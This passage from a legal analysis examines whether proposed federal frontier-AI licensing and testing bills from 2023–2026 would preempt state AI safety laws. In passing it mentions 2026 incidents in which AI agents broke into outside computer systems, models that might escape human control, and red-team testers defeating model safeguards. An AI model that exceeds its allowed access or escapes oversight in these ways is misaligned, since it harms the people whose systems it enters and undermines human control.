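One was whether the oversight body had to set *mandatory safety standards*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can sensibly license companies. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported licensing, suggested that the body might examine the safeguards built into a model, the developer's protection of its model weights, and tests for dangerous capabilities such as designing bioweapons. If the oversight body had set a maximum level of help that a model could give with making a pathogen, a state that set a stricter limit would have been second-guessing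 a federal decision, much as Minnesota did with its discharge limits. If the body had checked only that a testing program existed, a state could have argued that its own test filled a gap.

Incident reporting could have become a narrow area that only the federal government could regulate, as in the tanker case *Locke*, if Congress had ordered the oversight body to specify what developers must report.

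The senators also did not mention a *power to refuse or revoke a license*. Altman had proposed revocation in May, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) reported that he told Senator Lindsey Graham he would support an agency able to grant and withdraw licenses. Since the September outline made a license conditional on the four programs, the oversight body could presumably have refused a company that lacked one of them. It is much less clear whether it could have refused a company that had all four on the grounds that its model was too dangerous. A license without that power would have been closer to the registration that New York and Illinois now require. If the body did have the power, a developer could argue that federal approval settled whether a model was safe enough to release, although a similar power over the Chicago grain exchange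 did not displace Illinois law.

The statute's wording on state law would have mattered most. If it had made the oversight body's authority exclusive, it would probably have displaced state catastrophic-risk laws even if federal standards were weak, as happened with the warehouses. A savings clause covering the licensing provisions would probably have protected those laws even if the standards were demanding. If Congress had enacted the outline roughly as written, with neither clause, most state safety law would probably have survived, with courts striking down only the particular requirements that conflicted with federal ones.

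### Why it never became law

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. AGORA's AI policy database lists the framework as proposed but not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). In September 2024, a year after the announcement, the subcommittee was still holding oversight hearings on AI (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). No single event seems to have ended the effort, but the objections to licensing help explain why the framework was hard to turn into a bill.

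One objection was that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Large developers can afford lawyers and months of testing, but a startup may not be able to, and an agency that relies on the leading companies for expertise may write rules that suit them. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, were two of the best-known supporters of licensing, which added to the concern. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee against making licenses so hard to get that only a few big companies could qualify.

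Supporters answered that the license could be narrow. Smith thought models like GPT-4 would be relatively easy to regulate because there were so few of them. The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for detecting fraud, and the framework's conflict-of-interest rules were meant to reduce industry influence. These answers are fairly persuasive for a license limited to frontier models, but less so for the one Blumenthal and Hawley outlined, because including high-risk uses would have brought in many smaller companies.

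The other main objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the weights of even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive, and that developers who couldn't train models in the United States would train them elsewhere. He thought the government could effectively regulate only how people used and deployed models. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument because it sells chips to developers of every size. But the practical problem was real, since revoking a license cannot recall published weights.

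Earlier in the same hearing, Smith said that small open models can also be dangerous. He imagined a university researcher releasing a model that did only four things well, one of which could help create the next pandemic virus. A license required before publication would at least apply while the developer still controlled the weights. But Smith's example undermines the case for a narrow license, because a threshold high enough to spare startups and academics might miss that model. He called the problem a "conundrum" and didn't claim to have solved it.

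Some critics thought licensing might do too little. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking exercises. He wanted Congress to ban some uses of AI and to regulate how companies design their systems. Kennedy, by contrast, doubted that senators understood AI well enough to write a comprehensive bill and expected them to take "baby steps". Under his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, consumers would have been told when AI had generated content and who owned the system.

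Industry support later weakened too. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). His reversal came twenty months after the framework appeared, so it cannot explain why Congress failed to act in 2023. But when Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a new AI bill later in 2025, they could no longer count on the industry's best-known advocate of licensing.

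## The Senate proposals of 2024 and 2025: clearance before deployment

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that a federal body license frontier models solely to prevent the models from helping people develop weapons, including cyber weapons. This license was narrower than the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. The four senators turned their proposal into a bill that December. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, which would make developers submit their models for federal testing.

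Neither bill has a clause on state law, so a court applying either one would have to infer what Congress meant to leave to the states. The 2024 bill offers better evidence that Congress meant to occupy the field, because it would have created a permanent office with binding safety standards. The 2025 bill would create a seven-year testing program with no such standards.

### Four risks and a tiered license

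Romney and his colleagues described their framework in a letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators who had organized Senate AI briefings. The letter, published by the Office of Sen. Jack Reed (2024), named four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged other worries, such as fraud, bias and job losses, but left them to other legislation. They cited testimony from Rick Stevens, an Argonne National Laboratory official, that a small group with powerful AI tools might one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They conceded that much of the dangerous information was already online, but worried that one tool could collect it for people without expertise.

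The framework would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A model also had to be general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Federal oversight would have applied at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
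- **Development.** Developers would notify the oversight body before training a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft and leaks.
- **Deployment.** Developers would need a license before release, based on an evaluation of the four risks alone.

The license would have come in tiers that determined how a model could be released. A low-risk model might qualify for release with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. If federal officials had licensed a model for open release and a state had then restricted it to vetted customers, the state would have contradicted a specific federal judgment.

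The senators suggested four possible regulators without choosing one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. They did not mention the states.

In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic AI risk, urged the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. It argued that a highly capable autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The senators' bill still covered only misuse. This would have helped the states, whose laws also cover models that escape human control.

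### The 2024 bill: notice, review and a power to prohibit

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as cosponsors. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have run it, with staff on loan from eight federal agencies. The bill's definition of a covered model largely followed the framework's, but it added radiological risks to the list and included only models accessible to users in the United States.

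Under the clearance process in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA), the under secretary would have had one year to issue mandatory standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The under secretary would also have had to design an evaluation for every developer to use. It would have measured how much a model increased a person's ability to create a threat, compared with what the person could do without the model.

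A developer would have run this evaluation on its own model and sent in the results with a written notice. The under secretary could then open a review, which had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill no longer used the word "license" or included a general requirement of federal approval. It banned the deployment of a model only if the under secretary had prohibited it. The Secretary could have set a waiting period by regulation, but the bill itself did not require developers to wait for an answer. Some models would therefore have reached the public after federal officials received the test results and decided not to review them.

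Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and any breach of the act could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. Only federal officials could enforce the act. The senators did not take up Blumenthal and Hawley's suggestion to give state attorneys general a role.

### How the 2024 bill scores on the field indicators

The bill's provisions on federal safety standards best support the argument that it would have displaced state laws. It would have required the under secretary to issue standards for testing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, would have chosen standards for securing model weights. Developers would have had to follow both. These provisions resemble Title II of the tanker statute, which displaced state rules on tanker design.

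The requirement to test and notify applied to every developer of a covered model, which also supports finding that federal law would have occupied the field. But the optional review weakens the comparison with tankers, because a tanker could not carry oil until officials had certified it. If the under secretary never reviewed a model, a state that imposed its own conditions on it would not have contradicted any federal decision about that model. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a boat engine that lacked a propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them. The Court reasoned that a federal decision not to require something does not necessarily prevent states from requiring it.

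The Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described the bill as dealing "exclusively" with protecting national security from those risks. Such a strong claim of federal interest would have invited a comparison with *Hines*, but after *Hencely* a developer would still have needed a statute that excluded the states, or a significant conflict, to displace state law.

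The limits of the federal field are unusually clear, because the under secretary could not require developers to test for any danger outside the listed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill restricted only the under secretary's powers, so the argument a developer might have made, that Congress had decided nobody should require other tests, seems weak. Justice White reasoned similarly when he treated the Coast Guard's narrow limit on tanker size as a decision against a broader one, but he had a clause in the tanker statute to support his reading.

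The bill did not mention the states and had nothing like section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, so a court would probably have found no occupied field. If a court had found one anyway, it would probably have limited the field to safeguards against the listed risks. The hypothetical pathogen-test rule would have fallen within that field, because the federal evaluation already tested for biological risks.

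### The 2025 bill: compulsory testing without a passing grade

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, the same day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

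These developers would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the Secretary requested to carry it out, which could include the system's code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting both duties. Violators would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day, the same figure the 2024 bill set as the maximum.

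*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) described a duty to submit product information before deployment. The bill's text requires developers to supply materials "on request", so a developer that had joined the program and received no request could apparently deploy its system without submitting anything.

The department would offer classified testing, including attempts by expert teams to defeat a system's safeguards, and would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would also develop "recommended" ways to contain those risks, but developers would not have to follow them. The bill sets no standard that a system must pass, so a company that had cooperated with the testing could lawfully release its system the day after receiving an alarming report. The bar on deployment therefore enforces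 participation in testing, and the bill would give federal officials no power to block a dangerous model.

Even so, the bill would change current practice considerably. Federal review of frontier models before release is currently voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that his chamber would not act before its pre-election recess. The Senate appears not to have voted by early December 2026, and the bill will expire with this Congress in January unless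 both chambers pass it first.

### How S. 2938 scores on the field indicators

The bill is about as broad as a true license would be, because every covered developer must participate. But it contains no standards, and the Secretary could not issue safety rules or even change the definition of a covered system unless Congress approved the change by joint resolution. In the blood-clot case, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the FAA's many regulations to find that federal law occupied the field. That reasoning would not apply here, because there would be no federal safety regulations to rely on.

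The bill serves several federal interests. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the program to study loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary would turn a system into a weapon, and the "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". If the preempted field covered everything the program would study, it would include employment and consumer protection, which states have regulated for generations. Courts are unlikely to accept a field that wide, and the bill does not define a narrower one.

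The states could also argue that their laws serve a different purpose. The Energy Department would test systems in secret to advise Congress and the developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A public statement of how a company handles risk does not duplicate a classified test of its model. Overall, S. 2938 would be much weaker evidence than the 2024 bill that Congress had occupied the field.

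### Why a temporary program is weaker evidence

Courts infer that federal law occupies a field partly from signs that Congress considered its scheme complete. Hawley and Blumenthal present their program as a first step, with the stated purpose of giving Congress data for future oversight. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and then update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Because Congress would still be deciding what a license should require, it would not yet have written the complete set of rules from which a court could infer that it meant to exclude state rules.

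As a developer could point out, Congress can decide who will regulate AI before it decides how, and can suspend state law while it studies the problem. Even a temporary measure can preempt a great deal, since the moratorium on state AI laws that senators considered in 2025 would have lasted ten years. But the moratorium's drafters wrote the preemption into the text. The Senate struck that provision on July 1, 2025, a vote that *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls a clear rejection of the moratorium. Hawley and Blumenthal both voted to strike it, and three months later they introduced a bill with no preemption clause.

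The vote makes it hard to argue that the sponsors thought preemption was too obvious to mention. It doesn't prove what S. 2938 means, because a senator might oppose blocking state laws when there are no federal rules and still accept preemption as part of a federal program.

Preemption during a temporary program would also leave a gap. If a court found that S. 2938 occupied the field of frontier safety, the three state laws would become unenforceable while no federal official had power to set a safety standard. If Congress let the program expire, the states would have to rebuild their enforcement after seven years without it. The majority in the warehouse case accepted a gap of this kind only because Congress had made federal authority exclusive.

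Even the 1926 locomotive decision, which gave preemptive effect to power that an agency had not used, would not help a developer much, because the Secretary of Energy would have no power over the design of AI models.

The sunset might help the states more over time. Congress would have to decide whether to renew the program, and by then it would know how state laws had worked alongside it. If Congress renewed the program and again said nothing about state laws, the states could use the argument that succeeded in *Wyeth*, where Justice Stevens relied on Congress's long failure to displace lawsuits it knew about.

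The 2024 bill had no end date, so its office would have written, revised and defended standards indefinitely. A court could have compared each state duty with a federal rule on the same subject. That would have made it more plausible to claim that federal law occupied the field, though it would not have established it.

One passage in S. 2938 does recall the early history of nuclear power. The Secretary would have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control, and those options could include "potential nationalization". Requesting options would not create a federal monopoly, but if the government took over frontier development and later licensed private companies to resume it, frontier AI would have begun its licensing after a federal monopoly, as nuclear power did.

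### Why secrecy favors the federal government

Federal control of sensitive information gives developers a better argument. A thief would most want to steal the model weights, and every additional office that holds a copy is another target. Under S. 2938, the weights would go to a department that already guards nuclear secrets. If a state demanded its own copy, a developer could argue that Congress had chosen one secure place for the weights and that a second would defeat the purpose. In *Hines*, Justice Black similarly gave weight to Congress's efforts to protect registered noncitizens from intrusive state demands.

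A federal duty to hand over information does not usually prevent a state from asking for some of the same information, and similar duties did not exempt the Chicago grain exchange from Illinois law. S. 2938 does not forbid developers from showing their own code or test results to others. The 2024 bill would have required procedures to protect sensitive submissions, but the procedures would have governed only the federal office's handling of that material. None of the three states requires developers to hand over their model weights.

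The classified test results matter more. Federal testers might find a way around a model's safeguards that yields useful instructions for making a nerve agent. If the developer learned of this from a classified report and tightened its safety framework in response, California would require it to publish and justify the change, but the real reason would be classified.

Federal law would prevail in that case through ordinary conflict preemption. The effect on state law would be small, because SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or to comply with federal law. The developer could publish the new safeguard and withhold the reason for it. An Illinois auditor without a security clearance could not see the federal report, which is the same limited problem that restricted data would cause.

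A court might go further and hold that only the federal government may regulate the handling of classified test results. That would be field preemption, and the presumption against preemption would do little for a state that opposed it, because states have no tradition of controlling military secrets. But the field would be very small and would exclude tests that developers run for themselves, which are the main subject of the state laws.

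Restricted data about nuclear weapons is an exception, even when a developer's own tests produce it. In 2026 Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California proposed the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Energy Department test models for nuclear risks over seven years. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the act would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI in the previous five years. The argument for exclusive federal control would be strongest under such a bill, but would apply to only a small part of any state's law.

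### Which duties in SB 53 and SB 315 would be at risk

These predictions assume that Congress enacted one of the two Senate bills as written and that a court took the developer's arguments seriously.

| State duty | Under the 2024 bill | Under S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | At some risk on the listed weapons and cyber risks and on securing weights | Probably safe |
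| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Probably safe | Safe, except for classified findings |
| Report critical safety incidents | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Safe | Safe |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | At some risk on the same subjects as the framework | Safe, except for access to classified material |
| Keep a disclosure statement on file (Illinois) | Probably safe | Probably safe |

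A developer's duty to follow its safety framework would be the state duty most exposed to preemption under the 2024 bill. A developer might promise in its framework to test a model for biological risks for eight weeks, then stop after five. If five weeks satisfied the federal standard, the Commerce Department would have no objection, but California could still seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer would argue that the state was enforcing a stricter test than the federal one. California would answer that the company had set the longer period itself and could have promised less. That is a good answer to conflict preemption, but it would not save the duty if federal law occupied the field. Even then, the duty to follow the parts of the framework on loss of control would probably survive, because the federal evaluation would not cover that risk.

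State incident-reporting requirements look safer from preemption. Neither bill would require developers to report accidents to a federal agency, so a developer could not rely on *Locke*, which held that federal rules on reporting ship casualties displaced a state's. Classified testing would rarely trigger a state report anyway, because the state laws don't count deception as an incident when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

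Center Forward (2026), a policy group, notes that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at AI companies. That protection would probably survive under the test from Vera English's case.

A large developer that let its Illinois disclosure statement lapse could not lawfully operate a frontier model in the state, even if the Commerce Department had reviewed the model and found no reason to prohibit it. The filing duty would probably stand. Washington State could not turn away federally certified tankers over a disagreement about their design, but an out-of-date address has nothing to do with a model's design. A court might be less willing to enforce the duty if Illinois used a minor filing error to keep a cleared model out of the state for months.

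Under either bill, developers could make little use of the state provisions that accept compliance with federal rules. Those provisions depend on federal incident reporting, which neither bill includes, and Illinois also requires equivalent audits. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department arrange independent assessments where feasible, but they would be classified and would examine the model rather than the company's compliance with its own framework.

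## The 2026 bills: Congress writes the boundary itself

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill of 2026, on July 23. Section 9 lists three subjects on which states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers. The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 had no clause on state law. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act, a court would start with what the list covers, then have to decide whether federal law also occupied a field wider than the list.

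LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows four more sponsors, two from each party, and lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### A license for auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so.

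The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), which would need a license, the only true license in the bill. The Under Secretary would grant it after finding the IVO independent of the AI industry and its methods adequate. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

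If a report recommended fixes, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was addressing them, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill itself does not make release depend on the IVO's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems.

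Two other provisions would give the government some control over the models themselves. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so without one. But this requirement is registration, as in New York and Illinois, because the Under Secretary would have no stated power to reject a complete statement.

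The emergency power in section 8 is much stronger. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The process has two steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lapses after 45 days at most, and the developer can demand a hearing.
2. The Secretary issues a final order on a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a fresh finding.

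Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison. Still, developers would normally release models without asking permission, so the bill would be weaker evidence that Congress had occupied the field than a licensing requirement for reactors or an approval requirement for drugs.

Section 8 would also make the emergency process the "exclusive means" of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The word "exclusive" decided the warehouse case in 1947, but here it binds only federal departments, agencies, officers and employees, including the president. A developer who quoted it to defeat a state law would be taking it out of context. If the stated ground were imminent catastrophic risk, a president could not restrict a model under another statute, the way the administration used export controls against Fable 5.

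### The three subjects in section 9

Section 9 bars any state or local government from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in a "Covered Subject Area". The three areas are:

- disclosure by a developer about its models, its tests or its management of catastrophic risk
- audits and other checks of catastrophic-risk practices by someone other than the developer
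- reports by a developer to any government about safety or security incidents

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the section matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies" and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The verb "occupies" comes from field preemption, and the clause works like a field that Congress has written down, because it identifies by subject what states may not regulate.

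The sponsors also listed state powers that the section would leave alone. States could keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. They could not use the exception for rules on use to impose obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.

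The following table applies the bill as introduced to existing state duties, on the assumption that "new" obligations include those already in force.

| State duty | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Preempted | Disclosure about catastrophic risk |
| Follow the published framework | Unclear | Following a plan is not disclosure, an outside audit or a report |
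| Report critical safety incidents | Preempted | Incident reporting |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Preempted | Third-party auditing |
| Keep a disclosure statement on file (New York, Illinois) | Probably preempted | "Registration" appears in the clause, but in a passage about outside checks |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Survives | Not on the list |
| Register AI auditors (California) | Survives | The duty falls on auditors, not developers |

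The states would keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue over violations of the federal duties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. Congress combined federal rules with state enforcement in the same way for junk email. An attorney general might also sue a developer that published a safety framework and then ignored it, since ordinary consumer protection law prohibits deceiving customers and doesn't target AI developers.

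Conflict preemption could still limit California's registration of auditors. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a nonlawyer from preparing patent applications when the U.S. Patent Office had registered him to practice before it. Similarly, California could keep a register of AI auditors, but it probably couldn't use it to stop a federally licensed IVO from doing assessments that federal law required.

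### What "new" means, and what the list leaves out

The assumption about the word "new" is open to argument. The word could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, in which case all three existing laws would survive. It could also mean obligations beyond the federal ones, so that a state could keep an exact copy. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' summary and with the ban on *enforcing* state laws as well as adopting them. The second is more plausible. New York and Illinois already give developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same as the federal deadline, so they could argue that their duty adds nothing new. A court that agreed would still face the problem that only field preemption displaces an exact copy of a federal duty. Congress could avoid that argument by deleting "new".

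The gap is larger if a state regulates safety directly instead of requiring disclosure. The hypothetical pathogen-test rule would fail under section 9 because it requires an outside laboratory to evaluate the model and the developer to file the results with the state. The state could instead require the developer to run the test itself and ban the release of any model that gives useful help with making a pathogen. The developer would not have to disclose anything, hire an outside laboratory or report to the state. None of the three subjects clearly covers such a law, although it would restrict developers far more than anything California, New York or Illinois has enacted.

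A developer has two textual replies, but the state has the better argument on both. The developer could point to the condition on the exception for rules on use, which shows that the sponsors did not want states imposing obligations on the release of models. But that condition only limits what the exception protects, and a law outside the three subjects doesn't need the exception. The developer could also argue that any state official enforcing the ban would be assessing its compliance with a safety requirement, and that assessment by "a person other than its developer" is one of the three subjects. On that reading, almost any state safety rule would count as third-party auditing, and Congress would hardly have needed to list the other two subjects.

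Section 9 also covers companies that the main federal duties would not, because its definition of an AI developer has no minimum size. Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue spent $700 million on AI over three years and trained a frontier model. California would treat it as a large developer and require a safety framework. The federal bill would not require one, because the company's spending falls below the bill's spending threshold, which the Under Secretary could raise. Section 9 would still stop California from requiring one.

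There would also be a gap in time. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would apparently take effect on enactment, but large developers would not have to publish a federal framework for at least a year. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own publication duty.

### From a three-year freeze to a floor

The clause was broader in the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan first released in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It had a section titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt such laws for three years. The draft's duties for frontier developers would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking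 the Great American AI Act* (2026), so Congress would have had to reconsider preemption and the developers' duties at the same time.

People disagreed about how much state law the June clause would displace. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described it as preempting state laws "specifically targeting" model development. If courts gave effect to "specifically", a privacy or consumer law that applied to every business would be safe. But "development" is broad. A state law that forbids chatbots to send sexual messages to children may in practice dictate how developers train them, and a developer could argue that this makes it a law on model development.

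In July, Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so "sweeping" that the draft would do more harm than good as written. His worry seems justified for laws aimed at AI, but less so for general laws.

State legislators objected too. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress on June 16 asking it to remove the preemption. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

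In July the sponsors replaced "development" with the three catastrophic-risk subjects. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change addressed the central concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit. The states would therefore lose less authority under the July bill than under the June draft, but the loss would be permanent unless Congress acted again. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the June letter, was still criticizing a three-year provision at a conference on December 1. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

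Trahan moved further toward the states on November 19 with a new summary that changed section 9 to what she called "floor preemption". She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

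A federal floor requires comparing the strictness of state and federal laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a plan to let state laws stand if they are more protective than the bill, while Politico described a version that would preempt only less stringent state laws. A state law exactly as strict as the federal one would survive under Politico's description but perhaps not under Broadband Breakfast's.

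Most laws are stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, failed this year after the White House called it "unfixable", but he plans to bring it back. It would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but it would have let whistleblowers sue, which H.R. 9925 does not provide for. A court comparing whole laws would have to decide which difference mattered more. If it instead compared one duty at a time, Utah would lose its reporting deadline and keep its whistleblower protection. Congress should specify that courts compare laws duty by duty, since a judge has no good way to weigh a deadline against a right to sue.

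The industry objects that a floor would leave companies with fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December conference that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct contradictions between federal and state law. The two men's aims are more compatible than they sound, because a strong floor would give states less reason to legislate. A weak floor would probably produce the patchwork Schruers fears.

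### Other federal proposals

Some proposals would displace more state law than the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn describes a bill that would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, report to the Department of Homeland Security and publish transparency reports. The bill would also preempt state regulation of frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk". That scope is close to the field a court might have inferred from a nuclear-style license, and it would include the release ban that section 9 seems not to cover.

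Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have reportedly discussed a bill that would combine a federal power to block releases with an override of state laws. Such a power would be closer to a real license than anything in the FRONTIER Act. But if senators wrote the override into the text, courts would decide most cases by its wording, and the nuclear precedent would matter little. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it would need statutory language before a court could determine its effect on state law.

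The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has meanwhile tried to find preemption in existing law. On July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast, it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal regulation implicitly displaces state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. That would be conflict preemption rather than field preemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had replaced the Act in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it.

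H.R. 9925 will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, though the outcome is uncertain under a Republican president. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan bill.

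### What a written clause does to an unwritten field

When Congress specifies what a statute preempts, a court might look only at that text. The Supreme Court came close to adopting that rule in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a lawsuit by the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer. A federal statute required warnings on cigarette packages and barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" in the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. Justice Stevens reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that the statute preempts nothing further. The Court therefore considered only the clause. It rejected claims that the advertisements needed stronger warnings but let claims that the companies had lied or broken their own promises continue.

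Three years later the Court weakened that rule to an inference. *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995) arose from lawsuits against the manufacturers of two tractor-trailers that lacked antilock brakes and had jackknifed into oncoming traffic. Justice Thomas wrote that an express preemption clause supports an inference that Congress meant to preempt nothing else, but that other evidence can overcome it. A lower court had read *Cipollone* to mean that such a clause always rules out implied preemption. The manufacturers still lost, because a court had suspended the federal brake standard and there was no standard for the lawsuits to conflict with.

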